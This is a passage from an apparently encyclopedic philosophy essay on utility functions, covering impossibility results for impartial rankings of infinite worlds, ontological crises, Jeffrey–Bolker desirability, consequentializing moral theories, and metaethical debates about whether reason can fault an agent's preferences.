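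The lemma depends on the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. So Svensson's proof shows that a ranking exists but gives no way to find out how it ranks a particular pair of worlds.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that this was unavoidable, and Zame proved them right. Almost all of economics and classical analysis needs only a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which permits an infinite sequence of choices each depending on the ones before. Zame showed that the standard axioms of set theory together with dependent choice do not imply that a complete ranking of the required kind exists. He also showed that nobody can prove that a ranking defined by a formula of set theory satisfies both principles, even with the full axiom of choice. When welfare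 can take any value from 0 to 1, these results hold even for agents who accept only weak Pareto, the principle that a world is better if it is better for everyone.

The proof shows that any ranking that satisfies the principles is non-measurable. Suppose you create two worlds at random by drawing each person's welfare from the interval between 0 and 1. The probability that such a ranking places the first world at least as high as the second is undefined.

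Zame's further claim, that in nearly all pairs of worlds neither would rank above the other, is false. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modify Svensson's proof to get a complete impartial ranking that strictly orders almost every pair, although nobody can describe the order. Zame's error was to infer that the union of two sets contains no measurable part of positive size because neither set does. The inference is valid if the sets are measurable, which he assumes for the sake of contradiction when proving his other theorems, so those theorems still hold.

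Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose that in one world, Red, the people numbered 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on have a welfare of 1, and everyone else has 0. In another world, Blue, the 1s and 0s are swapped. Among the first 99 people, Blue has more total welfare, by 90 to 9. Among the first 999, Red has more, by 909 to 90, and the lead keeps switching as more people are counted. A complete ranking must still place Red above Blue, Blue above Red, or the two level.

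Red and Blue switch at 1, 10, 100 and so on, but any increasing sequence of switching points defines a pair of worlds in the same way. Deleting the first point swaps the two worlds, except for a finite block of people. Lauwers considers the collection of all sequences for which the ranking favours the second world of the pair. He proves that every infinite sequence has some infinite subsequences in the collection and some outside it. Such a collection is called a non-Ramsey set, and the standard axioms with dependent choice do not imply that one exists. Lauwers recalls Hermann Weyl's comparison of a proof like Svensson's to news that there is treasure somewhere, with no hint of where to dig, and adds that in this case nobody will ever find it.

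### Partial rankings and weights

One response is to accept a partial ranking that people can describe. On the overtaking criterion, A is better than B if, as we count through the population, A's running total eventually stays ahead of B's by at least some fixed amount. Evens is then better than Fours, because its lead after 4k people is k. The criterion doesn't rank Red and Blue, so it doesn't help an agent who has to choose between them. *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) also proves that no real-valued function agrees with all of the criterion's rankings, so a utility function can't represent it.

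Overtaking also depends on the order in which we count people. Let Odds be the world in which only the odd-numbered people have a welfare of 1. If we count 1, 2, 3, 4, the running totals of Odds and Evens are level after every second person, so neither world overtakes the other. If we count two odd numbers for each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, Odds moves ahead and stays ahead. If we count two even numbers for each odd one, Evens does. Generations have a natural order, but people scattered through an infinite space do not, and it would be strange if the order in which we counted them determined which world is better.

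An agent might instead compare long-run averages. The average welfare is 1/2 in Evens and 1/4 in Fours, so Evens is better. But changing the welfare of finitely many people doesn't change the long-run average, so by this criterion saving eight billion lives makes no difference. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys these and other proposals, including criteria that focus on the worst-off and criteria that use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities.

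Lauwers describes a way to complete the overtaking criterion. A "free ultrafilter" classifies every set of stopping points in the count as large or small, and whenever a set is small, the remaining stopping points form a large set. A then counts as at least as good as B if A's running total is at least as high as B's at a large set of stopping points. For Red and Blue, exactly one of three sets is large: the stopping points at which Red leads, those at which Blue leads, or those at which the totals are level. The method therefore always gives a verdict, though it may be a tie. But nobody can specify a free ultrafilter, and proving that they exist also requires a form of the axiom of choice. The method also oddly ranks a world in which one person has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0 above a world in which people have 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Both worlds have a total of 1, but the second's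 running total never quite reaches it.

People who want a complete ranking they can write down usually give up finite anonymity. Economists often multiply each generation's welfare by a discount factor that shrinks with time. As long as welfare is bounded, the weighted sum is finite and satisfies strong Pareto. But if the weight falls by 1% a year, one person alive today counts as much as about 150 people living 500 years from now. Frank Ramsey, the philosopher and economist, wrote in 1928 that discounting of this kind was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. Henry Sidgwick, one of the classical utilitarians, also held that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness.

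Weights that fall with distance in space raise the same objection, and someone also has to choose the point from which to measure. If every agent measures from their own location, two equally benevolent agents in different galaxies will have different utility functions. Each function is still complete, so this doesn't undermine the claim that a utility function settles what an agent should do. But neither function is impartial, and impartiality was the reason for wanting to count everyone.

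The theorems do not affect agents who don't aim to count everyone's welfare. If Ana cares only about her friends and family and a few promises, her utility depends on finitely many people, however many others exist. An egoist's utility function violates both principles, because it is indifferent to everyone else's gains and treats the egoist's own welfare as special. But Zame points out that the same mathematics applies to an agent's own infinite future. An immortal egoist who wants each day of her life to be as good as possible, and doesn't mind if any two days trade places, faces the same theorems with days in place of people.

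### Is the value within reach finite?

Another response is that no choice anyone makes will ever involve an infinite amount of value. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue for this from physics in *What is the upper limit of value?* They assume that nothing travels faster than light, that thermodynamic limits are unavoidable, and that there is a single universe to consider. They also assume that value is either a function of the physical world or something that physical brains assign to it. Anyone can then reach only a finite part of the universe, even if the whole universe is infinite.

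The argument starts with economic growth. If the world economy grew at 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would end up 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size. In that time, people could at best settle the Milky Way. Suppose they instantly turned its entire mass into human beings, about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them, who needed no food or air and each produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year. Measured against the value of everything humanity could invest today, that output would amount to an annual return of about 0.08%. Over longer periods, the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of the time, so any steady rate of compound growth would eventually outpace it.

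Sandberg and Manheim accept that people value things other than economic output, so they also argue from limits on information. A brain or computer made of finitely much matter can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. They estimate that the whole galaxy could store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits. If value exists only because physical beings assign it, there is a finite limit to how finely those beings can distinguish the values of outcomes and how far apart they can place them, though it is far larger than any economic limit.

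If they are right about what we can reach, the options open to a real agent differ in their effects on only finitely many people. A benevolent and impartial agent can then rank the options by choosing one as a baseline and, for each of the others, adding up the gains and subtracting the losses relative to it. Each sum is a real number, and because it has finitely many non-zero terms, the order of addition doesn't matter. The resulting ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. This is consistent with Basu and Mitra's theorem, since the worlds in the proof above differ for infinitely many people.

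This is enough for most practical purposes, but it doesn't establish the full claim. A ranking of every possible universe has to include universes with other laws of physics, in some of which a single act could benefit infinitely many people. Real agents can't completely ignore these universes, because they can't be certain which laws are true. Sandberg and Manheim concede that they have not absolutely refuted infinite value and that their argument does not justify giving it zero probability. An impartial agent with even a tiny credence that an act will have infinite effects needs a way to include those effects in its expected utility, just as Ana did when she could not rule out a Pasadena gamble.

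### When an agent's concepts change

Even in a small, finite universe, an agent may discover that their utility function refers to things that don't exist. Suppose a man in 1790 wants his mother's house to be full of caloric, the weightless fluid that chemists of the time believed heat to be, and wants his grandfather's ghost to rest in peace. He then learns that heat is the motion of tiny particles and that there are no ghosts. If his utility function counts units of caloric, it gives a warm house and a freezing one the same score, since neither contains any.

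In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this predicament an "ontological crisis". An agent's ontology here is the set of states and entities in its model of the world. De Blanc was writing about artificial agents, which might have goals defined in terms of one model and then replace that model with a better one. Such an agent can't use its old goal to choose between plans until it has worked out what the goal means in the new model.

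De Blanc proposed translating between the two models by comparing how their states behave. Each model gives the probability that an agent's action will lead from one state to another. He looks for a map from new states to old ones, and another map back, so that predicting and then translating matches translating and then predicting as closely as possible. The maps may be probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state is the average utility of its corresponding old states, weighted by those probabilities.

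Suppose a robot models its world as a corridor with four places, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, and then discovers that there are five. In both models, the robot hits a wall if it tries to go past either end, so the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one and are worth 0 and 3. The middle place in the new corridor has no exact counterpart. If the translation treats it as half like each of the old inner places, its utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

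This approach would work well for caloric. The fluid was supposed to flow from hot things to cold ones and warm the hands of anyone nearby, and heat in the modern sense does the same. It is less clear what to do about the ghost, because no state in the new model behaves like a restless ghost, and a procedure that looks for the closest match will find one however poor it is. The man may reasonably decide that he no longer has anything to worry about, or that he really wanted his family to honour his grandfather's memory, and his old utility function doesn't determine which.

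A translation that matches behaviour closely can also miss what a person cares about. If an impostor could imitate Ana's friend perfectly, a translation based on behaviour might count the impostor as her friend, even though Ana would want to know who it really was.

A defender of the original claim can reply that a complete utility function covers every possible universe, including those with no caloric and no ghosts, so an agent who had one would never need to translate it. This is true, but the agent would need to have already settled the value of every universe under every possible physics, including kinds of universe that nobody has thought of. The man in 1790 had values that guided him well until he learned more physics, but they were not a complete utility function.

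### Desirability without worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski says he thinks it is a mistake to start from complete descriptions of the universe. He also argues against an assumption he thinks is common, that the utility function must be computable. This means that a program could calculate the utility of any world, as precisely as we like, from finitely many facts about it. The remaining facts can then make only a tiny difference. A discounted sum of bounded welfare is computable in this sense, because the distant future gets hardly any weight. Long-run average welfare isn't, because the welfare of finitely many people doesn't determine it. The utility function in the procrastination paradox isn't computable either, because it depends on whether the agent ever presses a button. Demski doesn't think an agent with such preferences must be irrational.

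His alternative is the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In it, an agent assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions, such as "my friend comes to dinner". The desirability of a proposition is how good the agent would expect things to be if it were true. These propositions need not be built out of complete worlds. Bolker's axioms imply that the agent can always make a proposition more specific by adding detail.

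The desirabilities have to fit together. If X and Y cannot both be true, and at least one of them has a probability above zero, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X) × V(X) + P(Y) × V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)],

where P stands for probability and V for desirability. The desirability of "X or Y" is thus the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that her friend will come to dinner and they will have a pleasant evening, which has a desirability of 10, and a 10% chance that the friend will come and they will quarrel, which has a desirability of −6. The desirability of her friend's coming is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × −6) / 0.4 = 6. Ana can also divide the pleasant evenings into those with music and those without. If a third of the probability of a pleasant evening comes from evenings with music, and these have a desirability of 14, then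 those without music must have a desirability of 8 to keep the average at 10. But she could have started with the 10, and she never has to evaluate a complete history of the universe or know what her friend is physically made of.

Acts are propositions too, so Ana can compare the desirability of "I invite her" with that of "I don't". Comparing acts this way favours taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory does. Causal decision theorists can also use the framework, but they have to add an account of what acts cause.

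The framework makes the agent's change of concepts less dramatic. When Ana learns about quarks, she gains new propositions and must decide how probable they are given the old ones, but she can keep the proposition "my friend is happy" and its desirability. Demski argues that the framework also helps with uncomputable preferences. Suppose an agent cares only about whether they ever press a certain button, and initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to pressing it on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that they will ever press it is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1/3 after one day and 1/9 after three. The agent can calculate this easily, although no program could read the complete history and always determine whether it contains a press.

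In this framework, an agent who assigns a desirability to every proposition about their own acts can rank those acts without ranking universes. This helps the claim that a utility function settles what to do, but the claim is complicated by the fact that desirabilities depend on beliefs as well as values. If Ana came to think a quarrel as likely as a pleasant evening, the desirability of her friend's coming would fall from 6 to 2, even though she would still care about the same things. In general, more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities fits the same preferences, so we cannot always tell from an agent's choices which part comes from belief and which from value.

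### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of artificial agents, reviewed *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and agreed that the problem of changing concepts is real. She thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which agents form propositions, explain how desirabilities change when agents observe something, and include proofs that agents who follow the rules do well. Demski hopes to get these from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that others can't too easily exploit through bets. Kosoy was not convinced that logical induction could provide what a full solution needs.

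She is also sceptical about uncomputable utility functions. Theorists still don't understand the computable ones well, she says, so it is too early to insist on a more general theory. She gives an example in which Demski's way of handling the button fails. Someone picks a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The probability of any finite sequence of days is easy to calculate. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, a number known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to any desired precision. So an agent can have computable beliefs about each day and still be unable to compute its expected utility.

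Kosoy's own proposal is to keep the utility function but change what it is about. An agent who cares about people should have a function defined on people, with some model of what counts as a person, and should treat physics as a more detailed theory of how such things behave. Demski asked whether an agent who started out knowing so little about the microscopic details would fear every unusual experiment because it might destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent would not be completely ignorant, because it would also have hypotheses about the details and could learn which were right.

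She has developed the idea in a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. It represents uncertainty by a set of probability functions and evaluates each option by its worst expected utility within the set, like the cautious agent with imprecise credences who declined a bet. Kosoy assumes that a person's mind is a computation, and utility in her theory depends on which computations the universe runs. She acknowledges a drawback, which is that under what she calls the monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run. This seems to rule out preferring that a miserable life had never happened.

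Demski doubts that all human values are attached to definite objects in this way. Someone might want beautiful things to exist even if nobody ever sees them, and it is hard to say which things those are. People also think in several sets of concepts at once, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and have to work out how the values in one bear on the values in the other. He sees no reason to assume that they ever finish doing this and arrive at a function of a fixed list of entities. Kosoy replied that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that she would not expect a mathematical theory of rational agents to predict how a person will reconcile the economist's concepts with the hippie's.

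## Why should an agent do what its utility function says?

Suppose Ruth and Cal each have a complete utility function over histories. Ruth's function assigns each history the negative of the amount of suffering in it, which we assume is finite, so she always prefers less suffering. Cal's assigns the amount itself, so he always prefers more. A runaway train is heading for a child, and pulling a lever would stop it and prevent 40 units of suffering. Pulling the lever is therefore better by 40 according to Ruth's function and worse by 40 according to Cal's.

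Both functions satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Cal's ranking of lotteries is the reverse of Ruth's, and reversing a ranking preserves completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Any criticism of Cal based on the axioms would therefore apply equally to Ruth. Most people will still think that Cal should pull the lever. Whether they are right depends partly on what "should" means and partly on what a utility function is.

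### A utility function for any behaviour

On the constructivist reading, a utility function only records preferences. The agent prefers some options to others, and a theorist constructs numbers to match. Pulling the lever has a higher utility because Ruth prefers it, not the other way around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says roughly that to prefer A to B is to take A to be more desirable or choice-worthy, and adds that there is room for argument beyond this. Some economists go further and identify preferences with choices, so that what agents do reveals what they prefer.

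If choices are the only evidence, and the theorist may describe outcomes in as much detail as they like, then every agent maximizes some utility function. One such function is based on a list of what the agent would do in every situation it could face. It assigns 1 to each history in which the agent always acts as listed, and 0 to every other history. If the agent follows the list, its expected utility is 1, whatever chance events occur. A single departure permanently reduces its utility to 0. If there are no chance events, the only history assigned 1 is the one the agent's conduct actually produces.

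AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses this construction to show that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, which roughly means conforming to the axioms. It does so as part of a dispute over whether the axioms imply that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function could return 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

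The construction also covers the person who swapped A for B, swapped B for C, and then paid to get A back. That person ends up where they started with less money, but they may have wanted to make the trades themselves, just as someone might pay for a boat trip round a harbour because they enjoy the ride.

A function constructed in this way can't guide anyone. If Ruth pulls the wrong lever by mistake, the function assigns 1 to the history containing the mistake. The function doesn't help us predict her behaviour either. If we have watched her stop ten trains, one function that fits her behaviour so far assigns 1 to histories in which she stops the eleventh, and another assigns 1 to histories in which she lets it pass. So saying that an agent has a utility function tells us nothing about the agent unless we restrict the function's form or have other evidence about what the agent cares about.

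One could restrict the function to depend only on what goods the agent ends up with, as economists often do. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two examples of why this is too strict. Emily can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, and picks the red one more or less arbitrarily. Someone then offers her a pound to swap, and she refuses. Amartya takes a medium slice of cake when there are also a small slice and a large one, but would take the small slice if the large one weren't there. No function of mugs and money, or of cake alone, fits these choices. But both people's choices make sense if Emily minds giving up something she owns, and Amartya minds taking the biggest slice on offer.

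John Broome, a philosopher and economist, argued in the early 1990s that we need a principle for deciding which differences between outcomes may count. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. These preferences seem circular, but they aren't if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

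If Maurice may always distinguish outcomes like this, nobody can violate transitivity. Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. But then some preferences are irrational in themselves, which people who rely on the axioms alone usually want to deny.

### Writing duties as rankings

Moral philosophers have used the same freedom to redescribe outcomes. A consequentialist can agree that you mustn't kill one person to stop someone else from killing two, even though two deaths are worse than one, if your having killed someone makes the outcome worse in itself. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives a recipe for "consequentializing" a theory. He takes whatever is relevant to an act's rightness under the theory and uses it to rank outcomes, so that the right act is the one with the highest-ranked outcome. James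 Dreier had proposed something similar in 1993, and both think it works for every plausible moral theory. If they are right, someone who believes in duties can have a utility function too.

Some duties are easy to express in a utility function. For example, Ana's function can subtract utility for each promise she breaks. Constraints are harder to express this way. Portmore says in *Consequentializing Constraints* that a moral view includes a constraint against a type of act if it forbids you to perform one such act even to prevent two or more other people from each performing a comparable one.

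Emet's *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* shows why a single ranking for everyone can't capture some restrictions on killing. John mustn't kill one person to stop George from killing two, and George mustn't kill one person to stop John from killing two. Suppose both men use the same ranking and the killings are otherwise alike. "John kills one" must then rank below "George kills two", which ranks below "George kills one" because more killings are worse. "George kills one" must also rank below "John kills two", which ranks below "John kills one". So "John kills one" ranks below itself, which is impossible.

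The usual solution is to give each agent a different ranking. Suppose John's function subtracts 3 for each killing he commits and 1 for each killing anyone else commits. He won't kill one person to stop George from killing two, since −3 is less than −2. But he will kill one to stop George from killing five. Emet finds it implausible that a constraint should hold however many lives are at stake, so a threshold like this may be welcome.

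John could also have a stricter constraint. His function could give one killing by him more weight than all killings by other people combined, however many there are. He would then never do something certain to kill someone in order to prevent other killings, but he would still take a small enough risk of killing someone. A ban on taking any such risk, whatever the benefit, would require an infinite weight, which no real-valued function can assign. Such a ban also violates the continuity axiom.

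Suppose next that John will kill two people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Many people who accept the constraint think he mustn't kill today, even though he would commit all the killings. Consequentializers can handle this by letting the ranking change with time, so that each day John gives extra weight to the killings he commits that day. But then he has a different utility function every day, and the original claim was that a single function would settle everything.

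*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends another solution, in which everyone has the same ranking but applies it from their own point of view. John and George can both rank "I kill one person" below "someone else kills two". The function must then rank something other than states of the universe, because a complete physical description of a universe includes everything that John and George do but doesn't specify which of them I am.

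Permissions raise a different problem. Most people think you may either give a kidney to a stranger or keep it, though giving it would be morally better. If the right act is the one with the highest-ranked outcome, both acts can be right only if their outcomes tie, and then giving the kidney isn't better. Portmore uses two rankings, one for moral reasons and one for all reasons together, which a single utility function can't represent when they disagree. An act is wrong only if some alternative does better on both. Keeping the kidney is then permissible, because giving it does better only on the moral ranking.

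Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some moral theories can't be consequentialized. One kind allows moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Suppose you have promised your only free evening to two different friends, and your theory implies that you will act wrongly whichever promise you break. With finitely many options, at least one has the highest-ranked outcome, so the ranking makes that option right. Someone who believes in dilemmas therefore can't express that belief as a ranking of outcomes.

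Paul Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that the problem extends to two of the main traditions in ethics, Kant's and Aristotle's. He claims that the recipe either omits features that these theories use to judge acts, and so gets some verdicts wrong, or includes them and no longer yields a substantive form of consequentialism. Suppose an act is right if a virtuous person would do it. We could rank first whichever outcome contains the virtuous person's act, but we would have to know which act is right before we could rank the outcomes.

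*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* says that even if we can consequentialize a theory, the more important question is whether we should. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the resulting theories are gimmicky and explain too little. The history in which John kills ranks low because killing is wrong, or because he thinks it is, so the ranking isn't his reason for not killing. Even a utility function that matches someone's duties perfectly may therefore not be the reason they should do their duty.

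### Does the function come too late to help?

The decision theorist Martin Peterson makes a similar objection to expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method requires knowing which gambles an agent prefers before assigning any utilities. If Ruth asks which of two gambles to take, a theorist using this method can work out that the first has the higher expected utility only by knowing that she already prefers it. If she hasn't formed a preference yet, the theorist can't tell her which to take.

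In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier points out that "utility" and "preference" have no single uncontroversial meaning in decision theory. He also thinks it is misleading to read the theory as advice to maximize expected utility, because people who violate its axioms have no such utility function to maximize, and people who satisfy them are already maximizing one. He thinks the theory instead advises people to satisfy the axioms.

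This advice can be useful but is incomplete. The man in the first section was indifferent between his friend's chronic illness and a treatment with a 70% chance of curing her. Suppose he finds that he would refuse a treatment with an 80% chance. The axioms imply that he must change one of these preferences, but they don't determine which one. He could accept the second treatment or decide that he was wrong about the first.

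*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adopts the realist reading, on which utilities measure desires that exist before the agent makes a choice and help to explain it. The textbook considers giving each agent several functions, such as a moral one and an emotional one, but points out that we can't choose one act on moral grounds and, at the same time, a different one on emotional grounds. Our motives have to combine somehow into an overall ranking of our options, though the exact numbers a utility function assigns are an idealization.

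Realists can answer Peterson that if Ruth already cares about suffering to a specific degree, she can use this to choose between gambles she has never considered. They can also reject the trivial functions, because no one wants only to do exactly what they do. Emily, by contrast, may care about keeping what she owns, and psychologists can investigate whether this is because giving things up feels like a loss or because she regards them as part of herself.

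But realists have to explain why the agent should maximize the average utility. Suppose Ruth wants one outcome with strength 100, another with strength 50, and a third with strength 0. She prefers the middle outcome for certain to a coin flip between the others. On the constructivist reading, this means that the middle outcome has a utility above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the realist reading, its utility may be exactly 50 and Ruth may prefer it because she dislikes risk. Realists then need an argument that she is wrong to let risk count this way, and the construction of the numbers no longer provides one.

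Under realism, too, Ruth's utility function has only as much authority over her as her desires do. Cal's desires are just as real as hers and explain his behaviour just as well.

### Can reason criticize what Cal wants?

David Hume argued in 1739 that reason can't show that a desire is mistaken, because we use reason to discover what is true, and desires are neither true nor false. Reason can correct a desire that depends on a false belief, such as the belief that a certain fruit tastes good, and it can help us find better ways of getting what we want. But Hume said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If he is right, Cal need not be irrational in refusing to pull the lever. This doesn't show that he ought to refuse. Hume thought that we condemn cruelty because of how we feel about it, and we can condemn Cal without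 accusing him of a mistake.

Bernard Williams similarly argued in 1979 that you have a reason to do something only if you could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from your existing motivations. Your reasons can still differ from your present desires. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He wants to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to. Deliberation can also involve imagination, so you might discover that you want something you had never thought of.

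This kind of correction wouldn't save the child on the tracks. The man was mistaken about what was in the bottle, and a utility function over complete histories already distinguishes histories in which he drinks gin from those in which he drinks petrol. Cal knows exactly what will happen if he leaves the lever alone, and he wants it to happen. On Williams's view, we can call him cruel and stop him, but we can't truly say he has a reason to pull the lever.

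Williams's main argument is that people must be able to act on their reasons, and that a reason unconnected to someone's motivations could never explain what they do. Derek Parfit and other critics reply that this shows only that some people fail to respond to their reasons. Christine Korsgaard objected in 1986 that Williams hasn't shown which motivations reason can produce. If moral considerations can move every rational person, sound deliberation could lead Cal to pull the lever. But anyone who claims this has to explain how Cal would deliberate, since his ranking contains no inconsistency to start from.

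G. E. Moore's 1903 open question argument suggests that showing what maximizes Cal's utility isn't enough to show what he should do. Moore argued that "good" can't mean the same as any description of a thing's natural properties, because we can always sensibly ask whether something with those properties is good. Someone can likewise agree that leaving the lever alone maximizes Cal's expected utility and still ask whether he should leave it alone. If "should" simply meant "maximizes the agent's expected utility", that question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

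Moore's argument shows at most that the two expressions differ in meaning, or that any sameness of meaning is not obvious. They could still pick out the same thing. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and people once wondered what water was made of, but water is H₂O. So the argument doesn't prove that there are further facts about what Cal should do.

### Caligula and the man with odd Tuesdays

Cal resembles the "ideally coherent Caligula," a character introduced by Allan Gibbard and discussed by Sharon Street in a 2009 paper. This Caligula wants above all to torture people. He makes no factual errors, his values fit together perfectly, and he would keep them however long he thought about them. Street holds that what someone has reason to do depends on their own values and what follows from them, so she accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people.

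Most of us find that hard to believe. Street suggests that this is because we are imagining a human being, and a real person who enjoyed cruelty would almost certainly have other values that conflicted with it. The imaginary Caligula has none, so he is more like an alien than a Roman emperor. We would also have excellent reasons to lock him up, whatever his own reasons were. Street therefore agrees that someone must stop Caligula, and our feeling that someone must is no evidence against her view. A realist must also claim that Caligula himself has a reason to stop, which is what the two sides dispute. The example shows what Street's view implies, but it can't by itself show that the view is false.

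In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave an example that doesn't involve wickedness. A man cares about his own future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will be just as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was plainly irrational, although the man has no false beliefs.

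The man harms nobody else, so our verdict can't come from moral disapproval. But he isn't a good example of someone with a single, coherent utility function. Suppose the Tuesday pain is 100 units and the Wednesday pain is 1. On Monday he chooses the Tuesday pain because he counts it as nothing. On Tuesday he would give up anything worth less than 99 units to switch to the Wednesday pain. Perhaps he seems irrational because his values change every week in a way he can predict, and he keeps making arrangements he will want to undo.

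We could instead imagine someone who never minds Tuesday pains, even while he feels them. His values are then stable but less clearly irrational, since a sensation he doesn't mind may not be suffering. To keep Parfit's example, we have to insist that the man suffers terribly on Tuesdays and that this gives him a reason on Monday that he doesn't care about. Street denies that he has such a reason, as she does for Caligula. The example persuades many people that at least one kind of reason doesn't depend on present desires, but people who already accept Street's view can simply call the man eccentric.

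### "Should" as relative to a function

We could reconcile the verdicts about Ruth and Cal by saying that "should" is incomplete until we specify whose utility function we mean. Ruth and Cal should both pull the lever according to Ruth's function, but neither should according to Cal's. So if Ruth says "Cal should pull the lever" and Cal says "I shouldn't", both may be right, as with Ana and her brother in the first section.

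But they seem to disagree. A relativist can say that they disagree in what they want, since the lever can't be both up and down, and that they can argue, bargain or fight about it without disagreeing about any fact. This accurately describes how they would behave, but it fits less well with what Ruth thinks she is saying, which is that Cal would be doing something wrong, not only that she dislikes it.

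The relativist also has to say which function counts when a choice changes what the agent wants. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks how many drinks you should order for tonight if you have to order now. While sober, you prefer one drink to none or two, but after one you will often want another. You should order one if your present function counts, but you may do better to order two if the function you will have tonight counts. Neither function determines which of them you should use.

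### One fixed standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, proposed a different answer in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He says the word "sexy" can refer to a relation between an admirer and the person they admire, or to one particular admirer's taste. He thinks "right" works in the second way. When he calls something right, he is referring to a fixed function that depends on whether anyone was killed, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether there has been justice, and many other things. It doesn't depend on who is speaking or what they want.

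Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a pill that makes people want to kill. If someone slipped Ruth a pill that gave her Cal's utility function, a simple relativist would have to say that she should now leave the lever alone. On Yudkowsky's view, leaving it alone still wouldn't be right, and she would just have stopped caring about what is right.

A property can depend on a calculation without depending on anyone's opinion. Suppose your brain automatically labelled every group of objects by the remainder when you divide the number of objects by 5. A group of 17 would get the same label as a group of 2. The label would be the result of a calculation, though you might mistake it for a physical feature of the objects, like electric charge. You could still be right or wrong about a particular group, because 17 really does leave a remainder of 2. Yudkowsky thinks that moral judgments can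 be true or false in the same way, although the function they depend on is much too large for anyone to write down. It includes the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. A later section discusses whether ideal reflection can provide such a definite standard.

This is also his answer to Moore. If "good" refers to a function that counts happiness, survival, justice and so on, then "Why is happiness good?" is close to "Why does 4 equal 4?" The question feels open because we can't see the function we are using. This explanation fits Moore's observation, but it assumes that such a function exists and that "good" refers to it.

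Yudkowsky thinks no argument could move every possible mind, such as one that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips, and he doesn't claim that the standard would persuade Cal. Cal can agree that leaving the lever alone isn't right, in Yudkowsky's sense, and leave it alone anyway. He could also invent his own word for whatever ranks highest in his function, and fix its meaning just as firmly. Fixing what "right" refers to explains why pills don't change what is right, but it gives Cal no reason to care. If two people's functions still differ after each has considered every argument, they may mean different standards by "right". Yudkowsky hopes that humans are similar enough for this to be rare.

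Moral realists say that Cal is mistaken about more than the meaning of a word. They hold that there is one correct standard, whatever anyone wants or means, and that his function doesn't match it. Jennifer Rose Carr calls the correct ranking, with its numerical values, the "actual moral utility function". On this view, the original claim is true only of someone who has the correct function, and Cal's function, though complete, gives wrong answers to moral questions.

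Realism also makes it harder to know what to do. Jackson, who invented the case of Jill and the three drugs, thinks people should maximize expected moral utility, which combines their own credences with the correct values of the outcomes. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, objects that this advice is no more useful to someone who doesn't know the correct values than "prescribe the best drug" is to Jill. For example, people deciding whether to have a child may have to choose while unsure whether creating a happy person is good in itself.

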